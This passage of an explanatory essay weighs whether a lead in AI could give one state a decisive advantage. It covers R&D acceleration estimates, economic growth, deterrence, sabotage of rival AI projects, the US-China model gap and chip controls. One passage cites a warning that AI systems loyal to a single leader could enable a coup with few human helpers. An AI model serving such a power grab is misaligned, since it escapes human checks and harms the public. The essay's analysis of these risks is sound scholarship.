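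Bottlenecks would make the largest advantage much smaller. Suppose the leader's systems do 90 percent of a research programme 64 times as fast as its rival's, but the other 10 percent takes both equally long because it involves building chips or waiting for experiments. The leader then finishes the programme only 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 64), or about 8.8, times as fast. A rival that could steal or imitate enough to stay one month behind instead of six would face only a twofold advantage under monthly doubling. If progress reached a ceiling, the rival would reach it six months after the leader and the gap would close.

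Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is enough. An AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and for the first nine months people still do most of the work of improving it. After that the AI does most of this work, and progress speeds up. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months away from the point where its own AI starts doing most of the work. The leader would then have six months to disable the rival's project before it reached the same level.

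All of this depends on how late and how steep the acceleration is. Grace points out that if most of the improvement before the acceleration comes from the rest of the world, other projects should be improving about as fast as the leader. The leader could then pull away only near the end, when it would also have the least time to decide what to do.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, interviewing employees and reading internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

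Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times instead of about 2. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

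Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

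Google DeepMind, a close competitor, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

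The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. A doubling of speed is far from monthly doubling, but it already gives a company six months ahead the advantage that a year's lead used to give. Its rivals can narrow that advantage if their own AI systems speed up their research as much.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The United States led in technology for much of the last hundred years, but it produced only about a quarter of the world's output for most of that period. Other countries adopted its methods, and none of the leading economies grew fast enough to stay permanently ahead of the rest.

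Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued in 2025 that AI could break this pattern. If AI systems and robots can do nearly all work, a country can add workers as fast as it can build chips and machines. The new workers build more machines, and better technology makes each round of building faster. Davidson thought it plausible that the leading country could end up producing almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

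Suppose an economy doubles in one year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. A second country of the same original size starts on the same path a year later, when the leader is twice as large. Nine months after that, the leader has reached eight times its original size and the second country has grown by about 70 percent, so the leader is nearly five times as large. If both economies had instead doubled every year, the leader would have stayed twice as large.

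No economy can keep halving its doubling time, because factories need land, energy and materials, and people have to approve many of the projects. Other countries own much of the ore and energy the boom would need, and they could demand technology or a share of the output in return. They could also threaten the leader while they were still strong enough to hurt it. Davidson's scenario would take years of physical construction, much of it visible from space, so rivals would probably have more warning than they would of a sudden software breakthrough.

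### Workers who can be copied

The United States could not find enough capable and loyal people to run Iraq and Afghanistan. A government with advanced AI could run as many copies fluent in Arabic or Pashto as its chips allowed. Software could also check army payrolls for soldiers who did not exist, without a human official's incentive to give jobs to relatives.

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if an AI worked 100 times as fast as a human researcher, a company running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Their example is about AI research, but the same reasoning might apply to administration and intelligence analysis, which are also mostly office work.

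Soldiers are harder to replace, because someone or something has to be physically present at places like checkpoints. An occupation on the scale of Iraq's could need hundreds of thousands of robots, and factories would need time to build them. Cameras and AI analysts might reduce the number of robots needed by finding insurgents before they attacked. Surveillance would not make the population accept the government, though a government that could watch everyone constantly might need less acceptance.

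Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove two important limits on American power. The first is public tolerance for casualties. The Taliban won partly by waiting for American voters to tire of them, and few Americans would be killed or wounded if robots did the fighting. The second is that human soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought warned in 2025 that AI systems loyal to one leader could make a coup possible with very few human supporters, even in a democracy.

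### Threats to nuclear deterrence

Russia's nuclear weapons kept the American lead from becoming decisive, so a state leading in AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence to make its own lead decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can defeat its rivals in most conflicts but still fears their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. A cyberweapon that shut down a country's power grid would give its owner only subnuclear dominance.

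To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader might use AI to track submarines, find every mobile missile launcher or build a missile defence that works. Better software would help with all three, but each also needs large numbers of satellites, sensors or interceptors. The Golden Dome missile defence, for example, is years from completion. Unless AI also greatly sped up manufacturing, a six-month lead in models would end long before the leader had built the equipment.

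A president still could not test the whole attack in advance, and even a very capable AI could be missing one fact, such as the position of a submarine. But its estimates might be far better than a human planner's, and a president who had come to rely on it might believe them. The rival could respond by putting its forces on alert or preparing to launch on warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

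### Sabotage as a deterrent

A weaker state could attack a rival's AI project before its own nuclear weapons became useless. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will attack any AI project that threatens to give a rival control over them. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They reason that a government will not openly bid for dominance if it expects others to disable its project.

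They set out an order of escalation:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of its models.
3. Open cyberattacks damage data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader could not reliably protect itself. Building a large data centre deep underground would take several extra years, and spies and saboteurs could still get in. They want governments to make the threat clear to one another, keep data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. The threat of sabotage could also persuade governments to accept inspections.

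One objection is that a rival would not know when to act. Missile launches are easy to detect, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous system. METR's staff had eleven weeks of inside access to Anthropic and still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might act too late or attack something harmless.

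Cyberattacks may also do too little. A company can keep copies of a model in many places and repair damaged software within days or weeks. Bombs would do more lasting damage, but bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. The nearest precedent is the bombing of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and even there inspectors lost track of its uranium afterwards.

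The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A state with a second-strike force can safely wait, but sabotage has to come before the leader succeeds, which gives a nervous government a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, which would make its threats believable. They may be right about a project that is visibly close to success, but when progress is less obvious, sabotage seems more likely to delay a leader than to stop one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either.

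### The gap between American and Chinese models

By late 2026 China's best public models were probably between four and nine months behind America's in overall ability, and closer in some kinds of programming. The measured gap depends on the test and changed a good deal during the year.

In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 trailed only two American models on a broader index. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that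 China had caught up.

Hacking tests gave a very different result. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest models took full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

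The hacking tests are more relevant to a decisive advantage than the web-page test is, because breaking into other countries' systems is one of the few ways software alone could give a state power over its rivals.

Some analysts measure the gap in percentage points of performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. Small differences in benchmark scores can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. All these comparisons leave out models that companies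 use only internally.

### How Chinese companies keep up

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computers can download and run. Once a company publishes a model this way, no government can take it back. Advanced AI can therefore spread to many countries at once, much faster than nuclear technology spread to Pakistan and North Korea.

Chinese companies have also learned from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones. It also reports that analysts credited the Chinese companies with using their limited computing power more efficiently.

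Distillation resembles the catch-up growth that made China rich, but it is probably easier to stop. American AI companies are trying to block it, and they can keep their best models to themselves. A leader that stopped selling access would lose income, but its rivals would have less to copy.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September 2026. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow down too. If it is mostly homegrown, a pause would let China catch up or overtake.

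### Chips and foreign suppliers

Neither America nor China can build advanced AI alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A war over Taiwan could therefore stop American progress as well as Chinese. American chip and data-centre companies also need materials that China can withhold.

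The United States has used its position in this supply chain to hold China back. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of some of their own equipment. These controls are much closer to containment than anything Washington tried while China's economy was catching up, and they are possible because so few companies can make the equipment.

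The policy has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the first rules, and in 2023 the government banned those too. Donald Trump's administration blocked another weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Even so, Ahmed still listed export controls among the main pressures on Chinese companies in November 2026.

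Smugglers have weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed it was happening, according to PBS News.

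Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each shipment, inspectors would check that the chips were in the right place, and chips could shut down if they were in the wrong country. The main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. The system would work less well against China, which is learning to make its own chips.

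### Slow adoption

A country also has to put its technology to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this matters more than inventing it first, at least for technologies with uses throughout the economy. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook both Germany and Britain economically, mainly because American factories adopted machine tools more widely and the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

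On Ding's account, a few months' lead in the best models should matter little, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology and armies often take longer. The country that gains most from AI could be the one with the most people who know how to apply it, even if another country's laboratories are ahead.

His historical cases are strong evidence about machines that needed people to install and run them. Advanced AI could do some of that work itself, by rewriting a company's software or training its staff, so adoption might be faster than it was for machine tools or electricity. Some uses hardly depend on adoption. A company can set a new model to work on AI research the day it finishes training, and an intelligence agency could use it to break into foreign networks soon afterwards.
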